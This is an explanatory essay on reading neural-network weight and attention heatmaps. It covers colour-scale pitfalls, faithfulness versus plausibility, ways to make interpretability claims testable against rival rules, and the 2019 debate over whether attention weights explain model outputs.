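# Judging what a model has learned from weight heatmaps, and testing the judgement with numbers

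## What a weight heatmap shows and what people read from it

A heatmap shows numbers as colours. In research on neural networks, the numbers come from inside a trained model, and the colours lie over words, image regions or the cells of a table. Papers and audits print heatmaps as evidence of what a model has learned. A figure might show a bright square where the row for "she" crosses the column for "Anna", above a caption stating that the model has learned which noun each pronoun refers to.

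The caption gives a conclusion about the model's ability, based on the number that the bright square represents. Whether the number supports that conclusion depends on what the number measures, and also on things outside the model, such as the plotting software's colour scale and how the researchers worded the caption.

### Tokens, layers, parameters and heads

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small square patches in an image. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the network transforms these vectors in a series of stages called layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they depend on the input. A parameter is a number that is set during training and then stays the same for every input. The network multiplies activations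 by parameters to get the activations of the next layer.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. In a transformer, each position in the input gathers information from other positions through attention heads, many of which work in parallel. An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one position gives to another when gathering information, and each head has its own table of these weights. The part of the 2017 model that processed the source sentence had six layers with eight heads each, so it produced 48 tables per sentence. The usual reason for having several heads is that words relate to one another in several ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples, which verb a noun belongs to and whom "he" refers to. That reason for the design doesn't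 establish whether any particular head in a trained model tracks one of those relationships.

A "weight heatmap" can show either a model's parameters, which engineers also call "weights", or its attention weights. Attention weights are not parameters, because the model computes them anew for every input.

### From vectors to attention weights

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three tables of parameters and so obtains three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. It then computes

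softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions and d is the length of a query. The part before V produces the attention weights. The head compares the query of one position with the key of every position by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides each sum by √d. Softmax then raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each result and divides by the total, which makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

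This example uses the made-up sentence "Anna hurt herself", with d = 4 and small numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The query of "herself" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Word | Key | Query times key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| hurt | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| herself | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

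The powers add up to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 is 0.67. The head mixes the three value vectors in these proportions and passes the mixture on. A heatmap of this head has three rows of three squares, and the row for "herself" has its brightest square under "Anna". The heatmap does not show the value vectors, which carry the information that the head passes on.

How sharp the row looks depends partly on the divisor. Without the division by √4, the same query and keys would give weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because they suspected that large products push softmax into a range where training hardly makes progress. Their queries had 64 entries, so they divided by 8. Each row also adds up to 1, so some position receives weight even when no position holds anything useful.

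### Four kinds of picture

Readers meet at least four kinds of heatmap, and they can look alike on the page.

One kind of heatmap shows attention weights, sometimes from a single head and often after further processing. For instance, *GeoSEAN* (Syukron, Ekaputra and Widhianingsih, 2026) uses attention rollout to explain a system that names the Southeast Asian country in a photograph. Rollout averages the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, adds a term for information that bypasses the heads, rescales the rows and multiplies the tables of all layers together. The resulting heatmap covers only the image encoder. A separate small classifier names the country, so the heatmap would stay the same if that classifier gave a different answer.

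Processing the weights can change what the colours in a heatmap mean. *ViRA* (2026), which concerns models that inspect very large photographs, averages the attention from the model's final reply to the image over heads. It then divides the result by the attention that the image receives under a generic request to describe it, plus a small constant. This removes patches that attract attention under any request. The plotted number is therefore a ratio rather than a share of attention. The paper has heatmaps for the five open models it compares but not for the proprietary ones, because outsiders cannot access their attention weights.

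A saliency map scores each part of an input by its estimated influence on the output. Many methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel or a word vector changed slightly. The map depends on both the input and the chosen output. For example, the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, describes computing separate maps for the words "effusion" and "left" in the same answer. Class activation maps are also saliency maps. They apply to image classifiers that keep a coarse grid of features until the last step, and they show how much each cell of that grid adds to the score of a class such as "dog". The term is not always used this way, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses "saliency map" for a picture of attention weights.

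A parameter map colours each learned parameter by its value. In the 2017 transformer, the matrix that turns vectors into queries for one attention head has 512 rows and 64 columns, so its map has 32,768 squares. The map does not depend on any input, so a bright square cannot be a response to a word or object. To connect a square with a concept, someone has to work out what kind of activation that parameter multiplies and where the product goes.

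The last kind colours each token of a text by how strongly one unit of the model, a single entry in its activations, responds there. The equivalent for images is a row of patches. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of bird classifiers with units for named traits, shows the five patches with the highest activation for each of a few selected traits, including a hooked seabird bill and yellow wings. Inputs chosen this way are called top-activating examples, and they leave out all the inputs to which the unit responds more weakly.

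| Picture | Number behind the colour | Does it depend on the input? | Natural range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Share that one position gives another | Yes | 0 to 1, each row adding up to 1 |
| Saliency map | Estimated influence of an input part on an output | Yes, and on the chosen output | None |
| Parameter map | A learned parameter | No | None |
| Text coloured by a unit's response | Activation of one unit at each token | Yes | Varies with the unit |

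### What the colour scale does

Plotting software assigns a range of numbers to a range of colours. One common method, min–max scaling, subtracts the heatmap's smallest value from every value, then divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest, so that every heatmap fills the whole colour scale. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes this as the most common choice for class activation maps in its field, where they are used to find objects in images.

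Suppose a head gives four words the attention weights 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. Subtracting the smallest weight, 0.24, and dividing by the range, 0.02, gives stretched values of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The heatmap then shows one word at full brightness and another as dark, although the head spread its attention almost evenly. A head with weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 would produce the same picture. Stretching can also hide real differences, because a single very large value pushes all the others together at the bottom of the scale.

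The problem grows when a figure sets several maps side by side. If the software scales each map separately, every map has a spot of the brightest colour, and these spots look equally important even when their underlying values differ greatly. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one common maximum for the whole set. Separate scaling is still used, for example in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), a pathology paper that scaled attention from 0 to 1 within each tissue slide. The researchers chose this scaling out of restraint, avoiding smoothing and other cosmetic steps, and pathologists reviewed the maps. Even so, the warmest colour may represent different amounts of attention on different slides.

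The photographs from Southeast Asia show that a heatmap can give a different impression from a measurement. Syukron and colleagues scaled their attention scores to run from 0 to 1 and read three maps as "representative cases". In the one from Vietnam, they saw attention concentrated around shop signs, motorcycles, pedestrians and the road. They also used a separate program to detect objects, then divided the share of attention inside each object's box by the box's share of the image. Evenly spread attention gives a value of 1. The value was 0.88 for both motorcycles (963 detections) and people (2,298 detections). The highest value for any of the common categories was 1.02, for umbrellas. These totals can hide single images with a sharp focus, and the boxes include some background, but the totals don't support a general claim that motorcycles and pedestrians attract this encoder's attention.

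The choice of colours also affects how people read a heatmap. The popular "jet" palette runs from red through green to blue as importance falls. According to *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), its colours can interfere with those of the photograph underneath, and the unimportant regions stay visible and can draw attention. A colour bar showing the original numbers is easy to add and protects against most of these effects.

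### How the practice arose

Attention heatmaps came out of machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built a model that took a weighted mixture of the vectors for the English words each time it produced a French word. The weights formed a grid with English along one side and French along the other, much like the word alignments in older translation systems. Most bright squares lay on the diagonal, but they ran backwards where the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", because the French word order is reversed. Bahdanau and colleagues printed four grids, one for an arbitrary sentence and three for sentences drawn at random from the medium-length test sentences without unknown words. All four used the same scale, from black for 0 to white for 1. Many later researchers took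 less care in choosing examples and keeping the scale fixed. Bahdanau and colleagues also read the weights as the importance of each source word for the next French word, and others adopted this reading along with the heatmaps.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) was an early check on reading attention weights as word alignments in machine translation. It compared the weights with the output of a conventional alignment program and reported that attention may link words in ways that match neither the program's output nor human intuition.

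In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) trained a model to caption photographs and displayed where its attention lay at each word. The model had 196 attention weights per word, in a 14 by 14 grid. For display, the researchers enlarged the grid 16 times in each direction and blurred it, so the blur partly determines the shape of the soft halo around a frisbee. They concluded that the learned alignments "correspond very strongly with human intuition", and they used the maps to guess why some captions were wrong.

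The transformer made attention the model's main mechanism and gave researchers many more tables of weights to look at. In an appendix caption, Vaswani and colleagues described two heads in the fifth of six layers as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means linking a pronoun to what it stands for. Their evidence was one example sentence, with the attention from the word "its" drawn separately. In the main text, they wrote more confidently that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". Five years later, Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, stated as fact that each weight is "a direct indication of how important" a part of the input is. Other researchers had already disputed that claim. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how the field moved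 from looking at heads to removing them.

### A translation paper from 2026

Researchers still judge what a model has learned by looking at heatmaps of its weights. *Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models and Transformer-Based Machine Translation for English-Tamil* (Sriharshaa, Sivanesan and Jaya Nirmala, July 2026) shows heatmaps of last-layer attention weights for "representative examples". For mBART, a multilingual translation model, the example is one short sentence about a government's new health policies, translated in each direction. Most of the attention fell on the beginning and end of the source sentence. From this the researchers inferred that the model relies on global context and "accurately learns the sentence-level semantic relationships" of the two languages.

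Attention sinks would explain the pictures at least as well as that conclusion does. Transformers often develop these sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention whatever the rest of the sentence contains. In the small transformer of *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), a few positions, typically among the first tokens, took almost all the attention from every query. In mBART's source sentences, the first token is a marker that names the language, and the last tokens are full stops. If mBART has similar sinks at those positions, its heatmaps would be bright at the edges for reasons unconnected with meaning.

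Sriharshaa and colleagues also computed the entropy of the attention weights, which is found by multiplying each weight by its logarithm, adding up the products and reversing the sign. Low entropy means concentrated attention. Entropy avoids the problem with colour scales, because the weights 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 have an entropy of 1.386, the same to three decimals as a perfectly even spread, while 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 have 1.040. But it doesn't show what the attention is on, so a head that puts all its weight on the full stop has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. The researchers report that datasets with lower entropy got better translation scores. One noisy dataset had high entropy but also the highest word-overlap score in the comparison, 39.72, which they treat as inflated.

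*Vectorizing Classical Tamil* (2026), another Tamil study, shows how a count can change the reading. The researchers had a model relate verses to their commentaries and ranked 579,818 word pairs by attention weight. Ten of the top twenty pairs linked a word to the same word repeated in the commentary. The researchers concluded that the strongest attention follows repeated vocabulary and gives no sign that the model understands meaning. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but they were selected by rank, so nobody could choose them to make the result look better.

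Practice in image research is just as mixed. *A Light Bilevel Refinement Aligns Self-Supervised Representations for Stronger Task-Specific Learning* (2026) again shows maps for "representative examples", from datasets that the researchers picked partly because the objects stand out clearly to non-experts. In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) also printed chosen images, but they used object outlines to calculate the share of attention that falls on the object, and averaged it over all their validation images. *CBM-Bench* (2026) likewise uses coloured overlays to complement a measured score.

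### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to a person, and faithful if it matches how the model produces its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish the two, since an explanation can have either property without the other. They imagined a system that colours random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because they would learn to trust the answer when content words were coloured. But every heatmap would be unfaithful, because the coloured words and punctuation marks played no part in the model's decision.

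Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore measures only its plausibility. Experiments with real saliency maps suggest that viewers can learn little else from them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) had 50 people look at saliency maps and judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. The researchers had built the models so that they knew the answer, at least approximately. People judged correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. A later review of 68 user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that saliency maps sometimes helped but more often had no effect, and that they could lead people to misjudge which features a model relied on.

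Faithfulness is harder to establish because nobody can look up a model's reasoning and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open problem, with only indirect tests available. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, and proposed asking how faithful one is, for which model and on which inputs. They also pointed out that a heatmap amounts to a claim about which parts of the input matter more than others, and that this claim can fail a test. Ablation means removing or blocking part of a model or its input to see how the output changes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from a model's internal activations.

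## Turning the reading into a claim that can fail

A caption such as "the model has learned which noun each pronoun refers to" is hard to refute because it doesn't specify what evidence would count against it. If the head points to the wrong noun in the next sentence, a defender can say that another head handles such cases. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that untested intuitions of this kind had led researchers to false conclusions, and they showed step by step how to revise such a claim so that it can be tested.

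They started from the statement that neurons selective for some feature, such as curves, are the "foundation" of how networks function. No observation could contradict this, because "foundation" is too vague. The statement that such neurons exist could be shown to be false, but finding one is weak evidence that the network needs it. A better version predicts that removing these neurons will lower the network's accuracy. Their strongest version also predicts where accuracy should drop (on round objects, for neurons that respond to curves) and that the drop should be larger when the removed neurons are more selective. It also includes a competing explanation, that the network relies on combinations of neurons.

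### Four claims in one caption

Suppose a language model has 144 attention heads, in 12 layers of 12. A researcher prints five heatmaps of one head, each showing a sentence with three nouns before a pronoun. In all five, the head puts more attention weight on the noun the pronoun refers to than on either of the other two. The researcher writes in the caption that the head links pronouns to their nouns. A reader can take that caption to make four separate claims.

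| Claim | For this head | Result that would refute it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: the weight falls on X for inputs of kind Y | With three nouns before a pronoun, the largest noun weight falls on the right noun | On new sentences, this happens less often than the researcher said it would | Counting on fresh inputs |
| Encoding: the activations carry the concept | The activations at the pronoun reveal which noun it refers to | A probe reads the right noun no better than it does from a copy of the model with random parameters | Probe |
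| Use: the output depends on it | The model needs this head to get pronouns right | Removing the head does no more harm than removing a head chosen at random | Ablation |
| Concept: it is the concept itself, over a stated range of inputs | The head follows reference, and not word order or grammar, in English news reports | Where reference and a simpler rule give different nouns, the head follows the rule, or the pattern breaks down in part of the range | Inputs on which the rules disagree, drawn from the whole range |

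Support for one claim doesn't carry over to the others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. Leavitt and Morcos give an example of a pattern without much use. Researchers had found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text, but when others removed the neuron, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. A head can also be useful without following the concept. A head that passes on the subject of the sentence will often help with pronouns, because pronouns often refer to the subject.

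A caption's verb determines what it claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's insides into three levels. The lowest covers associations, the middle covers the effects of changing something in the model, and the top covers what would have happened on a particular input, along with claims that a component is necessary or is the only mechanism. "This head performs X" is a top-level claim, but a picture of attention weights is evidence at the lowest level, since nobody has changed anything in the model.

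In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take 53.5% of 185 claims as stronger than the method supported. For 12.4%, the gap was two levels. A language model did the main rating and people checked a sample. The 53.5% drops to 47% if stock phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as overstatement. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a sign that the findings are unreliable, because it measures only wording.

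Some researchers now begin with the output and look at attention afterwards. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) used patching, which replaces activations from one run of a model with activations from another. It kept the heads whose replacement most reduced the probability of a plural pronoun, then inspected their attention weights. Two heads attended to the nouns that the pronoun could refer to, and the paper suggested calling them "Pronoun Selection" heads. The patching is evidence for the use claim. The name also describes what the heads compute, so it needs evidence against simpler rules as well.

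### Rival rules

A rival rule is a simple rule that could produce the same picture without the claimed concept. For the constructed head, three candidates are the nearest noun, the subject of the sentence and the noun that is most common in ordinary English.

In "The woman found a parcel in the corridor before she left", the pronoun refers to the woman, who is also the subject, and "woman" is the most common of the three nouns. A bright square under "woman" therefore fits the subject rule and the most-common-noun rule as well as it fits reference. In "The woman found a parcel in the corridor and opened it", the pronoun refers to the parcel. The nearest-noun rule gives "corridor" and the other two rules give "woman", so a bright square under "parcel" counts against all three. It would still fit a rule that picks the object of the verb. Nobody can list every rival rule, so the concept claim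 holds only against the rules that someone has tried.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, made this kind of comparison on BERT, a language model that also has 12 layers of 12 heads. They checked whether the word that received most of a head's attention was one a pronoun referred back to. The fourth head in the fifth layer was right for 64% of pronouns. Picking the nearest mention of a person or thing was right for only 29%, so that rule can't explain the head's success. But a simple program that looked for matching words, and then for agreement in number, gender and person, reached 70%. The head's score doesn't show how much its success depends on that kind of agreement.

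The result can also depend on which sentences the comparison includes. Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, built an English–Russian translation model that could attend to the previous sentence, and tested whether its attention resolved pronouns or just pointed to the last noun. They compared the model's attention and a last-noun rule with the output of a standard program for linking pronouns to nouns. For "it", attention matched the program in 69% of cases and the last-noun rule in 72%. But most of the previous sentences had only one noun, so the rule had no other noun to pick. Among sentences with more than one noun, attention matched in 58% of cases and the rule in 52%. For "you" and "I", the best rule was to pick the first noun, and attention beat it by 4 points for "you" and 6 for "I".

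The program made mistakes, so Voita and colleagues also asked people to mark the right noun in 500 examples with "it". Where people found one in the previous sentence, attention matched their choice 72% of the time, and the last-noun rule matched it 54% of the time. This is much better evidence for the concept claim than the first comparison, but the attention weights were averaged over heads, so they don't support a claim about any single head.

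A model may also follow several rules at once. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested how ten language models fill in pronouns in short texts. In one text, a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", and the model has to fill in a pronoun for the technician. Keeping track of the technician gives "they", repeating the latest pronoun gives "she", and following the job's stereotype gives "he". Trinley and colleagues transplanted activations between texts to see which of these tendencies had an effect inside the models. None explained the behaviour alone, but a weighted mixture of the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of it. A test that only checks whether a head follows reference or a rival rule would miss such a mixture, so it helps to report how often the head agrees with each rule.

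### What to fix before testing

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a claim about a model's internal failures can fail a test only if it names a stable part of the model, predicts what will happen when someone intervenes, and has clear criteria for success. For the constructed head, the researcher has five things to settle before looking at any new results:

- The inputs. These include the kinds of text, the pronouns, and who decides which noun is right. In the study by Voita and colleagues, the program matched people's choices only 77% of the time, so a head could lose points for disagreeing with a wrong label.
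- The score. The largest noun weight is one option and the largest weight overall is another. They can differ a great deal, because more than half of the attention in BERT's sixth to tenth layers went to a marker that separates passages. Clark and colleagues left such markers out. Under a score that considers only nouns, a head can be right while giving almost no weight to any noun.
- The rival rules. The researcher writes them down precisely enough for a program to apply them to every sentence. "Subject", for example, needs a definition for sentences with two clauses.
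- The threshold. This says how often the head has to be right and by how much it has to beat the best rival rule. Someone who sets it afterwards can call almost any result a success.
- The split. The search set holds the sentences that the researcher uses to find the head and adjust the score, including the five in the heatmaps. The test set holds separate sentences for checking the finished claim. With 144 heads to look through, one of them may do well on a few sentences by luck.

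The use claim also needs a statement of its assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers that used causal language about models and found none with a section on the assumptions that would justify it. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result can't be generalized to the whole field, but two people who rated 30 papers found the same tendency. Lin and Liu want researchers to list their assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For an ablation of the constructed head, one assumption is that no other head compensates for the loss.

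### Four ways to go wrong

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with interpretability methods that return plausible explanations even for randomised networks, and distinguishes four failure modes.

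Estimation error means that the result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings. Five sentences are a small sample, and picking one head out of 144 without allowing for the number of heads repeats the mistake in the salmon study. The usual remedies are more data, error margins and corrections for multiple comparisons.

For the next two, the paper treats an explanation as a simpler model that has to answer questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone switched off a given head. The error of an explanation e is

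L(e) = average over questions q of D(N(q), S(q))

where N(q) is the network's answer, S(q) is the answer that the explanation gives, and D measures how far apart they are. Misspecification means that L stays high even for the best explanation of the permitted kind. Suppose a dozen heads share the work of linking pronouns to nouns. Every explanation of the form "this head does it" will then predict the model's behaviour badly, and a researcher who reports only the best head will hide that.

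Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper illustrates it with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. An explanation names the units that matter and treats the others as fixed at 0.

| Units that matter | Output stays correct with the others set to 0 | Right prediction for input 0 with A forced to 1 | Right prediction for input 0 with B forced to 1 |
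|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Removing units can't distinguish the three explanations. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help either, because A alone and B alone are the same size. Forcing each unit to 1 does distinguish them. If two heads of a language model duplicated each other in this way, removing either would change nothing. Ablating them one at a time would then seem to refute the claim that the model uses each head, although the model depends on the pair. Similarly, heatmaps on which the reference and a rival rule agree can't distinguish the two.

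The paper's remaining failure mode is a mismatch between what someone measures and what they claim. Its example is using a probe that reads a concept from the activations as evidence that the network computes the concept. Another is using an attention weight as evidence of understanding. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more exact value for the wrong quantity.

A researcher using the framework can choose the questions, or the list of permitted explanations, so that a preferred explanation wins. The paper acknowledges this gap, and its only remedy is for researchers to report the choice.

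### Looking as a way to find hypotheses

Someone has to look at a model before anyone can suggest that a head links pronouns to nouns. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) argues that this stage deserves more respect than it gets. In a mature field, researchers can use a single number to choose between a few known hypotheses. The paper argues that interpretability is too young for that, because nobody yet knows which hypotheses to consider. Observation came first in biology too, where researchers saw cells long before anyone counted white blood cells.

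Olah and Jermyn also distrust numbers that researchers adopt too early. They recall Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points with the same averages, spread and correlation but very different shapes. In their own work, a new training method looked promising on summary statistics, and they discovered that these were misleading only when they looked at the features the method produced. This is a good reason to look at examples while counting too, since a head's failures may all come from one kind of sentence.

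They propose a standard, the "signal of structure", for trusting a picture without statistics. The picture must contain a pattern too complex to be noise, and the pattern must come from the thing being studied, not from the measuring method or any other source. Hooke's drawings of cells meet this standard, even if he looked at hundreds of uninteresting things first. They think a parameter map of the connections between curve detectors in an image model also meets it. Some saliency maps don't, because they mostly repeat the structure of the photograph.

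The constructed head does not meet this standard. Its five heatmaps amount to five choices among three nouns, a very simple pattern that word order could have produced.

Researchers who ask for stricter tests still allow this kind of work. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step", and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts from its demands both exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses and studies of what people understand from an explanation. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that people may in practice use saliency maps by looking at them, in which case a good score for the map isn't enough and someone has to check that the viewers' conclusions help them with their task.

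The exemption applies only while the researcher presents the result as a hypothesis. For the constructed head, the researcher could write in an exploratory caption that in each of these five sentences, the noun the pronoun refers to gets more weight than any other noun, and that the head is a candidate for testing. The caption should also include the number of heads and sentences the researcher looked at before choosing these.

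## What the plotted weight measures

The cautious caption for the constructed head describes only where its attention weights fall. Readers may still take the brightest noun for the word that influenced the model most. Researchers first tested whether a large attention weight means a large influence during a dispute in 2019, and recently tested it again on models that answer questions about photographs. In parameter maps, a large value can belong to an input that carries no information about the concept, as a few lines of algebra show.

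### Attention compared with other measures of influence

The models in the 2019 dispute were simpler than transformers. In most of them, a recurrent encoder processed the text word by word in both directions and produced one vector per word. An attention layer then gave each vector a weight, and a small output layer turned the weighted sum into an answer, such as whether a film review was positive. There were far fewer steps between these weights and the answer than there are for a head in the middle of a transformer.

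In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain an answer, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different answer.

To check the agreement, they used the gradient, holding the attention weights fixed, and a leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output after deleting a word. They then compared how each measure ranked the words of a text, using Kendall's τ:

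τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives average values for some of the tasks. Where a task has two figures, each is the average for one of the two possible answers.

| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradient, word-by-word encoder |
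|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a simpler encoder, in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. Attention and gradient agreed much better with this encoder. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the weaker agreement, since its vector for one word can contain information from any other word.

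Long texts have many irrelevant words, and the arbitrary ranking of these words lowers τ. But this noise should also lower the agreement between the gradient and the leave-one-out score, and those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Attention may still pick out the same few top words and differ only further down the ranking. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, and they did not treat the gradient or the leave-one-out score as the truth about a model.

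For the other property, they kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times per text. In many texts the output hardly changed, even where one word had held a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the attention was on "waste". Moving it to "was" left the model's score at 0.01. The two heatmaps would lead a reader to blame different words for the same score.

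They measured the distance between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no word in common. Many values were near the maximum. The main exception was hospital notes about patients with diabetes, where changing the weights changed the answer, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, published the same year, Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the layer's input vectors by importance, regardless of which words the information in those vectors came from. They set some weights to zero in trained models, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed.

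In one of their designs, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted category in 9.2% to 14.4% of texts, depending on the dataset, while removing another sentence at random changed it in 1.8% to 5.4%. So the weights carry some information about influence, but in most texts the model chose the same category without the sentence it weighted most. This may be partly because several sentences in a text can each reveal the topic, as in a question about sport.

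Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the predicted category changed. Removing them in order of attention weight often took fewer removals than a random order. Ordering them by gradient usually took fewer still, and in ten of the 16 models with an encoder it took fewer than the attention order for more than half of the test texts.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. The search started afresh for every review. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, and it is no surprise that it usually succeeded. The search had also cut the weights off from the part of the model that computes them, so nobody had shown that a trained model would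 ever produce the alternatives. Even if a second explanation exists, the first may still be true.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four checks. In the first, they retrained the models with equal attention weights for all words. On two news datasets the score fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both datasets from the later checks, because attention can't explain the success of a model that does almost as well without it. On the diabetes notes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

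They also trained each model eight more times from different random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights stayed similar on short film-review sentences but varied considerably between runs on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less surprising. The same check matters for anyone who trains a model once and then describes what it attends to.

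Another check used a diagnostic network that processes each word separately and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. If the recurrent model's attention weights were arbitrary, they would not help this network. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
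|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Diagnostic network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Diagnostic network, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Diagnostic network, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Diagnostic network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

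The diagnostic network did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it had learned itself, and on film reviews it matched the recurrent model. The weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task, and a different network can use that information.

The adversary in the last row was Wiegreffe and Pinter's replacement for the search. They trained a complete second model to give the same outputs as the first while moving its attention away, by minimising

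difference in outputs − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more value on different attention. Because one set of parameters had to serve all texts, the adversary had far less freedom than the search. It still succeeded. With suitable values of λ, the adversaries matched the original F1 scores while their attention differed by an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51. These were less extreme than the weights from the search.

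The diagnostic network did poorly on three of the four tasks when guided by the adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that the original attention had captured something the adversary's had not. The comparison is a little unfair because the adversaries used for this check diverged further from the original, by about 0.58 to 0.65, and the diabetes adversary's own F1 score had dropped to 0.690.

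The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that models can give the same answers with quite different attention, and they wrote that this should give pause to anyone who wants one true account of how a model links inputs to outputs. Jain and Wallace's warning against naming the word "responsible" for an answer therefore stands. Their title is stronger than their evidence supports, though, because learned attention tends to favour words that are useful for the task. A researcher can use a check like the diagnostic network to defend the claim that a model gives more weight to informative words, but needs evidence from outside the heatmap to claim that the model gave an answer because of a particular word.

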